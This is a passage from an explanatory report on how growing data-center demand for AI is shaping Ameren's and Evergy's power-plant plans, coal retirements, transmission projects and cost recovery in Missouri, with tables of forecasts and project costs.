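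Customers will take years to reach their contracted peaks. When Evergy had signed contracts for 1.9 GW, it included only 1.3 GW in its 2030 forecast and expected the rest later, according to *Evergy Signs 1.9 GW Data Center ESAs, Raises Long-Term EPS Growth Target*, a summary on the investor site Rallies. But demand is already rising. Evergy's chief financial officer told investors that weather-adjusted commercial sales grew 3.8% in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because new data centers were starting up, according to Utility Dive.

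### Could the forecasts be too low?

Ameren's recent experience is the best argument against dismissing its demand forecasts as hype. In February 2025, it planned for 1,500 MW of new large customers by 2032, with 2,000 MW as an alternative. By May 2026, it had signed contracts for 2,800 MW, although those customers may not end up using that much power.

During 2026, Evergy also raised its forecast for retail sales growth through 2030 from 6% to between 7% and 8%, and it is negotiating with more customers. Projects can grow as well as shrink. In Leavenworth County, Kansas, just across the state line, the developer Cloverleaf doubled its Project Bluestem to 1.2 GW, with a gas plant on the site. A list of current announcements also leaves out later projects, which matter a great deal for a forecast of the 2030s.

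Data centers may use less power than they have contracted for. A company may build fewer buildings than it planned, install more efficient chips, or find that its AI services earn less than it hoped. Local opposition can stop a project late in the process. Utilities also have a financial reason to be optimistic about demand, because regulators let them earn a return on the money they invest in plants and lines. Evergy told investors that generation for new customers would add to its $21.6 billion capital plan.

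The upward revisions and the contracts make a large increase in demand likely over the next four or five years, though it may fall well short of 7,400 MW. The evidence for growth after about 2035 is much weaker because those forecasts depend on customers who haven't signed anything.

### Ameren Missouri's demand scenarios

A utility's resource plan forecasts long-term demand and identifies the power plants the utility intends to use to meet it. Ameren published its latest plan on September 28, 2026. Michels gave the demand assumptions in July and expected no material change before Ameren filed the plan. Those assumptions cover only new large customers, mostly data centers.

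| Scenario | 2030 | 2035 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3 GW | 2.8 GW | 4.1 GW |
| Base | 3.0 GW | 4.9 GW | 6.1 GW |
| High | 3.3 GW | 6.1 GW | 9.2 GW |

In the low scenario, demand doesn't reach the 2.8 GW already under contract until 2035, which could happen if current customers build slowly and no others make up the difference. The base scenario requires about 2 GW of further contracts by 2035. In that year, demand in the high scenario is more than twice that in the low one. The difference is 3.3 GW, more than one and a half times the size of the gas plant Michels was defending.

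In its 2025 plan, Ameren had also considered that data centers might leave. In two of that plan's seven scenarios, large-customer demand fell to 500 MW in 2039, and the company used those two to estimate the cost of having built plants early. In all three of the 2026 scenarios, demand is higher in 2046 than in 2035, so they are less useful for judging what happens to a gas plant if its main customers close halfway through its life.

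Ameren calculates how much more generating capacity it needs by taking the highest demand it expects in each season, adding the reserve that MISO requires, and subtracting what its plants can reliably supply. Winter is the hardest season to plan for, partly because MISO gives gas plants without a backup fuel less credit in cold weather, when gas can run short.

In the base scenario, Ameren would be 1,669 MW below MISO's requirement in the winter of 2030. That calculation includes Ameren's existing plants, those the PSC has approved and others then awaiting approval, but not the proposed 2,100 MW West Alton gas plant, north of St. Louis. Ameren also wants about 750 MW more than MISO requires, to prepare for extreme weather. Until Ameren can build enough, it plans to buy capacity from other suppliers.

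Michels also tested what would happen if no more large customers signed up. Ameren would still be short of capacity, even with West Alton. With all the other plants in the 2025 plan but without West Alton, Ameren would lack enough annual energy for many years, but would have enough in most years from 2036. Michels said that an annual total can hide shortages in particular hours, and that the surplus would be much smaller than the company had in the 2000s. Even so, the need for new plants in the early 2030s is based largely on signed contracts, while much of the later construction depends on a forecast.

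### What Ameren would build, and when

Ameren would add 10,600 MW of gas turbines by the end of its 20-year plan (Walton, 2026). That is about half of what all of Missouri's power plants can now produce in summer. The table compares the new plan, in Ameren Missouri's *Integrated Resource Plan*, with the 2025 plan that Michels described. The solar figures leave out 900 MW that Ameren already operates.

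| Resource | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | When Ameren would add it under the 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 6,100 MW | 10,600 MW | 1,900 MW in 2029, 2,100 MW by 2031, 2,800 MW by 2035, 1,400 MW by 2042, 2,400 MW after 2040 |
| Gas fuel cells | None | 500 MW | 2036–2040 |
| Nuclear | 1,500 MW | 1,200 MW | 2036–2040 |
| Solar | 1,800 MW | 3,600 MW | 1,300 MW through 2030, 1,050 MW in 2031–2035, 1,250 MW in 2036–2045 |
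| Wind | 2,000 MW | 1,500 MW | 2031–2035 |
| Batteries | 1,800 MW | 2,400 MW | Through 2030 |

Ameren would also retire 1,800 MW of gas plants by 2040, so its gas turbine capacity would increase by a net 8,800 MW. An Illinois climate law requires the company to close its gas plants in that state by then, and it would have to replace their capacity even without data centers.

The gas plants are either simple-cycle or combined-cycle. A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and releases the hot exhaust, and is suited to short periods of high demand. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel and can run economically most of the time. Michels assumed that West Alton, a combined-cycle plant, would run at 80% of capacity on average and produce 14.7 TWh a year. Simple-cycle plants with the same total capacity, running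 at 20%, would produce 3.7 TWh. West Alton alone would supply roughly 70% of the about 21 TWh a year that the customers under contract would use at full demand.

Batteries store electricity from other plants rather than generate it. Ameren's earlier modeling assumed lithium-ion batteries that last four hours at full output. On that assumption, 2,400 MW of them would hold 9,600 MWh, enough to run the contracted data centers for about four hours. They could help meet a winter evening peak but couldn't supply enough power through a week of cold, cloudy weather.

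The least certain parts of the plan are the new nuclear plant and the fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Michels told the PSC that the industry has little experience with fuel cells on a large scale. He ruled out new nuclear plants for the early 2030s because they take a long time to build and can go only on certain sites. Ameren also expects to ask to extend the operating license of its Callaway nuclear plant past 2044.

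The PSC has already approved some of the plan's projects: the 800 MW Castle Bluff gas plant in October 2024; the 800 MW Big Hollow gas plant, with 400 MW of batteries, in February 2026; and a 250 MW solar project in Callaway County in May 2026. In July Ameren had applications pending for West Alton, another 400 MW of solar and 545 MW of batteries.

The six projects Ameren proposed on December 4 would add 675 MW of batteries and 550 MW of solar in 2028 and 2029, Kroesen reported. Three of the four batteries would go in or next to existing Ameren solar sites, and the fourth next to a substation. The proposals bring the total approved or proposed to about 1,200 of the 1,300 MW of solar planned through 2030, and 1,620 of the 2,400 MW of batteries. Ameren acknowledged that some of its investments depend on whether the expected demand appears. It can therefore still cancel or postpone much of the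 later construction, although a half-built plant is hard to abandon.

### What the plants would cost

Ameren's public timeline does not include a total cost. The market research firm Industrial Info Resources is tracking more than $12 billion worth of active and proposed Ameren projects, including about $4.6 billion for gas projects in Missouri, according to its *Ameren Plots Natural Gas-Fired Growth through 2045*. These totals cover only projects in the firm's database, so they leave out much of what Ameren would build in the 2030s and 2040s.

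Michels testified that the capital cost is about $9.6 billion for 4,600 MW of solar and about $7 billion for 3,000 MW of wind. At those prices, the 3,600 MW of solar and 1,500 MW of wind in the 2026 plan would cost about $11 billion. The plan also includes gas, batteries, fuel cells and a nuclear plant, so its full cost must be well over $12 billion.

Michels estimated that West Alton would raise the total cost of serving customers by 3% to 5%, compared with building nothing in its place and relying on the market. The total covers everything customers pay for over the study period, including fuel and existing plants, with future costs discounted to today's money. Michels also wrote that West Alton would cost $427 million more than simple-cycle plants with the same capacity, or about 0.4% of the total. The total must therefore be roughly $107 billion, and West Alton would add about $3 billion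 to $5 billion. These calculations used the 2025 plan, so they don't include the larger gas program that Ameren adopted in September.

### Coal, carbon and the missing net-zero goal

Ameren has two coal plants left, Sioux and Labadie. Under its 2025 plan, it could close Sioux, which is nearly 60 years old, between the end of 2031 and the end of 2035. Two of the four units at Labadie, west of St. Louis, would close at the end of 2036 and the other two at the end of 2042. The new timeline has Sioux closing by the end of 2035 and all four Labadie units by 2042. It lists no Labadie closures in 2036, so two of the units could run up to six years longer than Ameren had planned.

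Under the previous plan, Ameren Missouri also intended to cut its carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 levels by 60% by 2030 and 85% by 2040, and to reach net zero by 2045. Net zero means that any remaining emissions are balanced by removing the same amount from the air. Grumke reported that the 2026 plan dropped the earlier language about net zero. The change fits Ameren's plan to add 2,400 MW of gas turbines after 2040, since new gas plants normally run for decades.

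Data centers make the old targets difficult to meet, as a rough calculation shows. In the base scenario, large customers would use about 36 TWh a year by 2035. The solar and wind farms Ameren would add by then would produce about 11 TWh a year if they performed as Michels assumed. The new nuclear plant would not yet be running, so gas, coal or purchased power would have to supply the other 25 TWh or so. A combined-cycle gas plant typically emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so generating 25 TWh at such plants would emit about 10 million tonnes a year.

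Closing Sioux would offset part of that increase, because a coal plant emits more than twice as much per MWh as a gas plant. New gas plants may also displace coal power elsewhere in MISO's market. But Ameren would build much of the new gas capacity to serve additional demand, and that part can't count as a replacement for coal. Emissions from Ameren's plants could well rise in the years before Sioux closes.

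### Objections to Ameren's plan, and its replies

In October, a group marched to Ameren's St. Louis headquarters to demand lower bills and cleaner energy, according to *Missouri activists protest Ameren plan to power data centers* (Grumke, 2026). The marchers included Patricia Schuba, president of the Labadie Environmental Organization. Environmental advocates had already objected that Ameren's plan to power data centers would make the utility more dependent on fossil fuels. Executives answered that they had included a variety of resources in the plan to keep power reliable and manage costs, Walton reported.

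The advocates are right about gas, because gas turbine capacity grows by more than solar, wind and nuclear capacity combined, even after the retirements. Ameren responds mainly by citing reliability. Ameren Missouri (2026) described West Alton as "always-on generation" that could run in a wide range of conditions. Solar power alone could not supply data centers at night.

Michels argued that a group of simple-cycle plants could match West Alton's capacity but would produce about 11 TWh less each year. Making up the difference would cost a further $9.6 billion with the 4,600 MW of solar mentioned above, or $7 billion with the 3,000 MW of wind. Michels also doubted that Ameren could find and connect so many projects within five years.

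This comparison counts only the capital cost of solar and wind, although neither needs fuel and West Alton would burn gas for decades at unpredictable prices. It also tests solar and wind separately, but a utility would more likely combine them with each other and with batteries. A full comparison might still favor the gas plant, particularly if speed matters. But the testimony compares West Alton's total long-run cost only with that of simple-cycle plants or of no replacement.

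Gas plants can also fail in cold weather. Ameren has finished adding oil as a backup fuel at its Peno Creek gas plant and is doing the same at Audrain. That should make both more dependable in winter, though it adds to the cost of relying on gas.

### Evergy's plans in Missouri and Kansas

Evergy plans to build more than 5 GW of power plants through 2032, including 3.9 GW of gas, close to 800 MW of solar and 450 MW of batteries. Its chief executive, David Campbell, gave these figures on the August earnings call, Utility Dive reported. The figures cover both Kansas and Missouri. The new plants would add about a third to Evergy's 15.8 GW fleet.

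A widely shared account calls the program a $5.3 billion upgrade of Missouri's grid. It comes from *AI Data Centers Drive Missouri's $5.3B Grid Upgrade* (Mills, 2026), which attributes the amount to Evergy without naming a filing. The headline is wrong because the program also includes Kansas and consists largely of power plants. The amount also looks too low to be the full cost, since it works out to about $1 million per MW, half of what Ameren assumes for solar. Evergy's $21.6 billion capital plan is better documented. It covers five years of spending on plants, transmission and local networks in both states, according to Industrial Info Resources. Neither figure is the cost of serving data centers in Missouri.

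Mills also reports that Evergy would delay the retirement or conversion of about 2.8 GW of coal capacity across Kansas and Missouri by at least five years. Evergy's filings confirm several delays but suggest that little of the 2.8 GW belongs to Evergy Missouri West. According to Evergy Missouri West's *August 2026 Revised Preferred Plan* (2026), the plan the utility filed in May 2026 postponed the retirement of unit 3 at the Jeffrey coal plant by five years, to March 2036; the conversion of Jeffrey's unit 2 from coal to gas from 2030 to 2035; and the retirement of a unit at Lake Road, in St. Joseph, by seven years, to March 2038.

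Jeffrey is in Kansas, and Missouri West has only a small share of it. Evergy's *2026 Integrated Resource Plan Update* (2026) compares the company's 2025 and 2026 plans. The 2025 plan for Missouri West had 59 MW of coal retiring within ten years, probably its share of Jeffrey 3, and the 2026 plan has none. Missouri West listed no other retirements through 2045. Most of the 2.8 GW must therefore belong to Evergy's Kansas company or to Evergy Metro, which serves customers in both states.

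The May 2026 plan also shifted Missouri West toward gas. It reduced the five 150 MW additions in the 2025 version to one, a solar project in 2035. Missouri West would also take half the output of further combined-cycle gas plants in 2036 and 2040. In August the company told the PSC that its strategy had become "materially inconsistent" with the May filing, and submitted a revision.

Data centers are one of several reasons Evergy is keeping coal plants open. Industrial Info Resources reports that Evergy agreed to delay the retirement of its Lawrence plant in Kansas to supply Panasonic's new electric vehicle battery factory. In Lawrence Journal-World's *Evergy drops plans to end coal burning at Lawrence Energy Center*, a company spokeswoman gave two reasons: customers were expanding or moving to the region, and several episodes of severe weather had led regulators to change the rules on how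 much generation utilities need. She did not name any industry. AI accounts for only part of the extra coal pollution, and the filings don't give enough detail to work out how much.

Critics objected to the shift before most of the new contracts existed. Evergy's 2025 updates delayed coal retirements, added gas and cut back renewable energy. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, then questioned whether the company could still meet its pledge of net-zero emissions by 2045 and what the gas plants would cost customers, in *Evergy leans into fossil fuels as it backtracks on climate commitments*. The Sierra Club, the advocacy group Renew Missouri and the city of Kansas City filed comments on the 2026 plans in late July, according to the docket of the Missouri Public Service Commission (2026).

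Evergy Metro (2026) and Evergy Missouri West (2026) marked the coal price forecasts in their plans as confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. Coal prices help determine whether it is cheaper to keep an old coal plant running or replace it.

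## Which power lines must be built or replaced, and what will they cost?

Even if Ameren and Evergy build every power plant in their plans, they may be unable to supply a particular data center because the lines leading to it can't carry enough power. How much the lines can carry depends on heat, voltage and stability, and on how well the network works when equipment fails.

### Why a large customer can require new lines

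Heat limits how much current most short lines can carry, and 20% more current produces 44% more heat. After other equipment has failed, a line may briefly run up to a higher emergency limit.

On a long line, voltage is often the tighter limit. Voltage at the far end falls as the load there grows. If it falls too far, motors stall, equipment shuts off, and the voltage may collapse across a district. Thicker wire does little to prevent this, so utilities install capacitors near the customer to support the voltage, or they build another line.

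Stability concerns the first seconds after a disturbance. Generators across the eastern half of the country turn in step, and when a short circuit knocks out a line, the remaining lines must be strong enough to keep them in step. Data centers add to the difficulty because many switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and the sudden loss of several hundred megawatts of demand can push voltage and frequency too high.

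Under NERC's standards, planners must also ensure that the grid stays within its limits after losing any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in the system.

Suppose two lines feed a town whose demand peaks at 400 MW, and each line can safely carry 600 MW. At the peak, each carries 200 MW. If a storm brings one down, the other can carry all 400 MW. Then a 500 MW data center opens and peak demand rises to 900 MW. With both lines working, each carries 450 MW, which is still within its limit. But if one fails, the other would have to carry 900 MW, one and a half times its limit. The town can therefore rely on only 600 MW, even though the two lines can carry 1,200 MW together.

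A third line of the same size would solve the problem, because if one line failed, the other two could carry 1,200 MW. The utility could also restring both existing lines to carry at least 900 MW each, or the data center could agree to shed 300 MW as soon as a line fails. A 200 MW data center would have needed none of this. The cost of serving new customers therefore rises in jumps, and a customer whose demand exceeds the spare capacity can trigger a project many times larger than its neighbor did.

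Even a modest new load can require grid upgrades. MISO (2025) reviewed a plan by Glencoe Light & Power, a city utility in Minnesota, to serve a new 40 MW customer. The utility needed a new substation on an existing 115 kV line, and capacitors to keep the voltage from dropping too low if two grid elements failed one after the other. The project would cost $6.5 million, or about $160,000 per megawatt of new load.

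### Connections, local reinforcement and regional lines

The substation in Glencoe is an example of a customer's own connection. It exists only because of that customer, so its cost is easy to identify. A large data center usually connects through a substation with several transformers and one or more short high-voltage lines.

The cost of reinforcing the surrounding network is harder to attribute to any one customer, because the demand of many customers adds up on the same equipment. Utilities install larger transformers, replace the wires on nearby lines or add substations. Ameren hopes to build a substation named Katy near Columbia in 2027, according to *Ameren plans to build 'Katy' electric substation near Columbia* (Schleis, 2026). Individual projects can be cheap. Ameren Missouri told regulators in its *EIR Second Quarter 2026 Report* (2026) that upgrading two rural substations will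 cost it about $6.8 million, of which a grant covers $3 million.

MISO's 2024 plan contains 459 local projects meant to improve reliability and meet local load growth. They include 932 miles of line and cost $6.7 billion across 15 states, according to Enlit World's *MISO board approves ‘historic’ 8,000km transmission package*. Much of the work for data centers probably falls into this group, but the total does not separate data centers from new suburbs and factories, or Missouri from the other states.

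Regional lines carry power between distant parts of the network. They cost the most and attract the most attention, and planners nearly always justify them by citing several benefits.

### The main regional projects in Missouri

The table's costs for northern Missouri come from the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Report and Order* (2025) and its *Staff Recommendation* (2025). The schedule for eastern Missouri comes from Ameren's *Eastern Missouri Grid Transformation Project* (2026).

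| Project | Route and voltage | Estimated cost | Main reasons given | Status | Expected in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairport–Denny–Iowa border | 44 miles in DeKalb, Gentry and Worth counties, 345 kV | $88.8 million | Wind and solar, overloaded lines, reliability | PSC approved it in December 2025 | 2030 |
| Denny–Zachary–Thomas Hill–Maywood | Just over 200 miles from DeKalb County to near Palmyra, with a branch south to Thomas Hill, 345 kV | $490.6 million | Wind and solar, overloaded lines, reliability | PSC approved it in July 2025 | 2030 |
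| Maywood–Mississippi River | 9 miles from near Palmyra to the Illinois border, 345 kV | $31.7 million | Wind and solar, overloaded lines, reliability | PSC approved it in December 2025 | By 2030 |
| Eastern Missouri | More than 130 miles from near Palmyra to St. Louis, mainly 345 kV | No separate figure | Aging equipment, capacity, reliability | Ameren planned to apply to the PSC in 2026 | 2032 |
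| MoMENT | 216 miles across western and central Missouri, 345 kV | No total; $250 million federal grant requested | Transfers between MISO, SPP and Associated Electric | Partners applied for the grant in May 2026 | No date |
| Montgomery–Callaway | 30 miles, two 345 kV circuits | No total | New power plants, mainly those using Grain Belt | Ameren applied to the PSC in November 2025 | 2029 |
| Grain Belt Express | About 800 miles from Kansas through Missouri to Indiana, direct current | $11 billion for the whole line | Wind and solar | PSC approved it in October 2023; federal review continues | 2028 under an earlier schedule |

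None of these projects has data centers as its main stated purpose.

### Northern Missouri and MISO's 2022 portfolio

The top three projects in the table are Missouri's part of a $10.3 billion portfolio that MISO approved in 2022. Ameren Transmission Company of Illinois, a sister company of Ameren Missouri that builds only transmission, will build and run them. A joint commission of city utilities will own 49% of much of the new line.

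MISO's reasons for the portfolio predate the AI surge. In a 2018 study of wind and solar power, it found that once they supplied more than 30% of the region's electricity, lines on Ameren's system in Missouri would overheat unless utilities substantially expanded the network. From mid-2019 to the end of 2020, MISO and its members developed the three 20-year scenarios on which the portfolio is based. MISO looked for overloads using the most modest scenario, in which demand kept growing at the same rate as it was then.

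MISO identified eight lines or other elements in Missouri that the portfolio would relieve. Without it, each would be loaded to more than 95% of its emergency limit in the worst case. MISO counted an element as relieved if the portfolio reduced its loading by more than 5% and brought it below 100% of the limit. This test is fairly generous, since an element at 96% has not yet exceeded its limit. Together with other lines from Iowa to Michigan, the Missouri lines would also raise the power MISO can move between the east and west of its region from 3,773 MW to 6,000 MW.

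Utilities would therefore be building these lines even without AI. Data centers could use the capacity, and if they grow faster than planners assumed in 2020, the lines will fill sooner. Ameren already puts more emphasis on demand. Its *Energy reliability and economic development project greenlit for northern Missouri* (2026) cites customers who "require more and more energy", alongside reliability and access to cheaper power.

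The three projects would cost about $611 million in Missouri, or $2.4 million a mile, but the total could rise. The PSC's *Order Granting Certificate of Convenience and Necessity* (2025) requires the company to put the 100-mile section from Denny to Zachary on shared towers with Associated Electric's 161 kV line. Landowners strongly preferred shared towers because they take less new land, but the company estimated that they would cost $48.5 million more than separate towers. If the $490.6 million in the table assumes separate towers, the three projects would cost about $660 million.

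MISO's 2022 estimate for the projects was higher, at $390 million, $769 million and $301 million, or $1.46 billion in all, but it includes the parts in Iowa and Illinois. The $769 million project lies entirely in Missouri, and its estimate has since fallen by more than a third, although the two estimates may not cover exactly the same work. Through competitive bidding, Ameren won a $273 million contract to build part of that project, according to T&D World's *MISO Selects Ameren Transmission for $273M Transmission Project in Missouri* (2024).

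The $611 million is small beside Ameren's 20-year program to build power plants, which will cost well over $12 billion, about 20 times as much. Missouri customers also pay part of the cost of regional lines in other states, and customers elsewhere pay part of the cost of Missouri's.

### Eastern Missouri and MISO's 2024 portfolio

MISO's second portfolio, from December 2024, is twice as large. PJM and MISO's *MISO Tranche 2.1 Evaluation Update* (2025) lists 24 projects costing $21.8 billion, including a network of 765 kV lines, with completion dates between 2032 and 2034. The Missouri project in PJM and MISO's *LRTP Update* (2024) is a 345 kV line that runs from Maywood, where the northern lines meet, south along the Mississippi to the St. Louis area.

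Ameren would rebuild most of the line along existing routes and add a substation, Graus, in St. Charles County. One of its main reasons is that existing equipment is old. Along much of the route, the new 345 kV circuit would share towers with a 138 or 161 kV line. Because the project combines replacement with expansion, no simple rule divides its cost between the two. Shawn Schukar, who heads Ameren's transmission business, told residents that growing communities need reliable power to attract businesses (Ameren, 2026). He had earlier mentioned "energy-intensive industries", which would include data centers, in T&D World's *MISO Selects Ameren to Build Critical Grid Infrastructure Projects*.

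That article put Ameren's share of the portfolio at about $1.3 billion, spread over Missouri, Illinois and other states. Costs per mile give a rough range for eastern Missouri. At the northern projects' average, 130 miles would cost about $310 million. At the average for the whole 2024 portfolio, $6 million a mile, the total would be about $780 million. The portfolio's many larger 765 kV lines raise its average, but the eastern project passes through suburbs and a city, where construction is expensive.

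Regulators disagree about whether the portfolio is worth its cost. MISO's *MTEP24 Executive Summary* (2024) puts the benefits at 1.8 to 3.5 times the costs. The utility regulators of North Dakota, Montana, Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana argued in a complaint that the benefits are less than the costs (Concerned Commissions, 2025). Missouri's commission did not join the complaint. Strong growth in data centers would help MISO's case, because lines that carry more power save customers more money.

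In February 2026 the PSC approved the Missouri part of the Grand Tower Crossing line, a smaller project farther south that would cross the Mississippi to connect Perry County with southwest Illinois. Ameren's *Improved energy reliability coming soon to communities in southwest Illinois, southeast Missouri* (2026) lists the line's benefits as reliability and access to more sources of energy.

### Lines across the seams

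The Needs Study does not divide SPP's $7.7 billion plan from 2024 by state, and SPP has since carried out another round of planning. The missing Missouri figure is a serious gap because developers plan most of the state's new data centers around Kansas City, in SPP's part of Missouri. Much more information is public about Ameren's part, where developers plan fewer data centers.

MISO and SPP have also agreed on five joint projects, with 490 miles of line along the seam between their territories. Subtracting the local and regional projects from MISO's $30 billion 2024 plan leaves roughly $1.5 billion for these. The projects are meant to let about 28 GW of new power plants connect to the grid. E&E News' *DOE's $8B kill list hits major grid projects* reported that federal funding cuts had hit them, and that data centers may be the region's biggest reason for needing them by the time they open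 in 2031. Michael Goggin of Grid Strategies told the outlet that a stronger seam would help new customers of all kinds, as well as generators.

MoMENT, the most ambitious proposal for Missouri's own seams, would connect MISO, Associated Electric and SPP through the middle of the state. Ameren, Associated Electric, Evergy, both grid operators and the PSC applied together for federal money. According to Ameren Missouri, the project would have four sections of line and five substations and add 1,500 to 2,500 MW of capacity. Its 216 miles of line would cost about $520 million at the northern projects' cost per mile, and probably more because 134 of those miles would carry two circuits. The $250 million federal grant would cover less than half of that.

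### Grain Belt Express and the line in Montgomery and Callaway counties

Grain Belt Express would carry wind and solar power from southwest Kansas to Missouri and on to Indiana. The developer, Invenergy, plans to use direct current, which flows one way instead of reversing 120 times a second like the current in the ordinary grid. Direct current loses less power over long distances but needs an expensive converter station at each connection.

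In 2023 the PSC allowed Invenergy to raise the line's capacity from 4,000 to 5,000 MW and deliver half of it in Missouri (KCUR, *Grain Belt Express, which will transport clean energy to Missouri*, 2023). Missouri's 2,500 MW is nearly as much as Ameren's data center customers have contracted for. The line would not replace all the power plants those customers require, because output in Kansas will sometimes be low when demand in Missouri is high.

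The cost of the Grain Belt Express line rose from $7 billion in February 2025, according to KCUR's *Grain Belt Express files dozens of eminent domain petitions in Missouri* (2025), to $11 billion by January 2026, according to OK Energy Today's *Illinois Supreme Court Sides With Grain Belt Express Developer* (2026). Both figures cover the whole line, not just the part in Missouri.

Invenergy now plans to build the line in two phases. *EIS-0554*, a draft environmental study by the Department of Energy, describes a first phase that runs 542 miles from Ford County, Kansas, to Monroe County in northeast Missouri, with a 36-mile conventional line called the Tiger Connector. Grain Belt Express told landowners to expect construction-related activity on this phase in 2026.

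Invenergy, the project's developer, had filed nearly 40 petitions by early 2025 to obtain rights over Missouri land whose owners had not agreed to sell. In July 2025, the Department of Energy withdrew its conditional offer of a loan guarantee. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled 6–0 for Invenergy in January 2026, but only on whether it had met the state's financing requirements. According to the Federal Permitting Dashboard, the developer paused its federal permitting until January 2026. The Dashboard's *FAST-41 Missed Date* (2026) reports that a required consultation with historic preservation officials had not begun by its July 1 deadline, and that federal agencies expected to finish their review in January 2027. The project now looks unlikely to be completed in 2028.

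Ameren's planned line between Callaway and Montgomery counties depends largely on the Grain Belt project. It would connect the Burns and Montgomery substations, almost entirely alongside land Ameren already uses for lines. Google is developing its data center in Montgomery County, but Samuel Gardner, Ameren's project manager, said in KBIA's *New Ameren transmission line planned for Montgomery and Callaway counties* that the line is needed because of the power Grain Belt would bring into central Missouri. The law requires Ameren to give new generators access to its network. Gardner said Invenergy would pay for "the vast majority" of the work and Ameren would pay for the rest.

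Ameren Missouri's *Montgomery-Callaway Connector Project* likewise says that MISO's reason for the line is new energy sources owned by other companies. A data center in the area might still benefit from the line, but its location alone is not evidence that AI caused the expense.

### Replacing the wires on existing towers

Most of these lines will open between 2029 and 2034. Many data centers will start up before then, since Ameren expects about 3 GW of demand from new large customers by 2030. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, argues that permits, regulation and equipment shortages limit what utilities nationwide can build before 2030, and that making better use of existing equipment is the most practical approach until then.

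Reconductoring, or replacing a line's wires, is the most substantial way to get more capacity from an existing line. Older lines usually have aluminum wires around a steel core, which stretches as it warms and makes the line sag. Advanced wires have a lighter core that stretches less, so they can run hotter and carry more current without hanging too close to the ground. The utility keeps its towers and its right to use the land, and avoids most disputes over routes.

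The federal money that Jereza promised in August came from a program the Department of Energy had opened in March. On September 24 the department chose 31 projects in 26 states, with a total cost of $5.25 billion, according to its *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026). The government would pay $1.9 billion and the recipients the other $3.35 billion. Utilities would restring or rebuild more than 1,500 miles of line and install other equipment on nearly 21,000 miles, making room for more than 23 GW. In October the department confirmed nearly $967 million more for grid projects, according to Pattanaik's *US Department of Energy allocates $967m to modernise power grid* (2026).

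The Associated Press article *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (Levy and Daly, 2026) describes the 23 GW as enough for 16 million homes. But the projects only add capacity to power lines, so power plants would still have to generate the electricity for those homes. Adding up the gains on separate lines also overstates what the whole network can deliver, because once a utility strengthens one line, the next weakest part of the network limits how much power can flow.

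The cost of upgrading lines varies widely. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, plans to upgrade 125 miles of line for $159.7 million and gain about 1,900 MW of capacity, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States to Strengthen Reliability* (2026). That is $1.3 million a mile, about half the cost of new lines in northern Missouri. It is also $84,000 per MW, compared with an average of about $230,000 for all 31 projects. In Pennsylvania, the utility PPL is receiving a $71.5 million grant for roughly 30 miles of existing line. The grant alone comes to $2.4 million a mile, as much as a new line in northern Missouri.

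For comparison, the northern Missouri projects would add 2,227 MW of transfer capacity across MISO. That would cost $270,000 per MW counting only the Missouri sections, or $660,000 per MW using MISO's 2022 estimate for the entire projects. These costs aren't directly comparable with those of reconductoring, because extra capacity on one line may not help move power between states. They do suggest that reconductoring is often cheaper, though the saving depends on the line.

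Ameren Missouri is part of one of the chosen projects, a $75.6 million program of new wires and weather sensors with $37 million of federal support, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of Energy Selects Pitch Aeronautics for Grid Upgrade Plan*. Its partners are Ameren Illinois, a New Mexico utility and Pitch Aeronautics. The two Ameren companies would restring two sections of high-voltage line and expect to more than double the power each can carry in any weather. Doubling would be enough in the town example, because either line could then carry all 900 MW alone. Ameren has not estimated what customers would save, and the Department of Energy may still change the terms before making the award.

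Schukar said the program would not remove the need for new lines. His company earns a return on building them, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the physics supports it. New wires add little capacity to a long line limited by voltage or stability. The transformers at each end must also be able to carry the extra power, weak old towers may need replacing, and the utility has to switch the line off while crews work. Running more current through a line wastes more power as heat.

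### Getting more from lines as they are

Dynamic line rating can let a power line carry more electricity without new wires. Sensors measure temperature, wind and sunlight along the line, and software uses the readings to calculate how much it can carry. This replaces a fixed limit that assumes hot weather. In March 2026, Ameren announced a test of the method (Ameren, 2026). It is installing 30 sensors on some of its most congested lines, according to KBSI's *Ameren testing new technology to boost grid capacity and reliability*.

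This suits wind power particularly well, since the wind that drives the turbines also cools the wires. It could also help in cold snaps, when electric heating raises demand. The benefit is smallest on hot, windless afternoons, when air conditioners are running and the town in the example needs its lines most. Under the N-1 rule, a utility can't rely on weather-dependent capacity to promise a new data center year-round service.

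Other devices shift power from a full line to nearby lines with spare capacity. They cannot add capacity, so they don't help where every route is full. If a town had two identical lines and one failed, these devices would be useless because there would be no other line to take the power.

### Data centers that cut their use

A data center can avoid some construction by using less power when the grid is short of capacity. In the example, it would shed 300 of its 500 MW if a line failed at the town's peak. If the town needed only 250 MW when the line failed, shedding 150 MW would be enough. If failures at the peak lasted ten hours a year, the data center would lose 3,000 MWh, less than 0.1% of what it would use running at full power all year. By comparison, a third line could cost tens of millions of dollars and take years to build.

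Data center operators can reduce their demand on the grid by postponing some computing, moving it to another site, or switching to batteries and generators. A small share of the year's hours accounts for much of the cost of congestion, so even brief cuts could save a great deal of money. Brief cuts would not help with a line that is overloaded for much of the year.

The data center must cut its power use quickly and reliably because a line can exceed its normal limit only briefly. It would need automatic controls, and the utility would need a contract that lets it disconnect a customer who doesn't respond. A tornado that destroys towers might leave the line out of service for weeks, far longer than batteries last. Generators burn fuel and pollute, and their permits often restrict their hours. An AI company may also prefer paying for a line to leaving expensive chips idle, particularly if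 its customers expect immediate answers.

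## Who pays for the upgrades under Missouri and federal rules?

Even a data center that cuts its power use when the grid is most strained needs a connection, and often new power plants and lines. The utility usually pays for the plants and lines first, then recovers the money from customers over several decades. Which customers pay depends partly on the PSC and partly on FERC.

### How an investment reaches a bill

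In a rate case, the PSC works out how much a utility needs to collect from its customers each year. Regulators call this total the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

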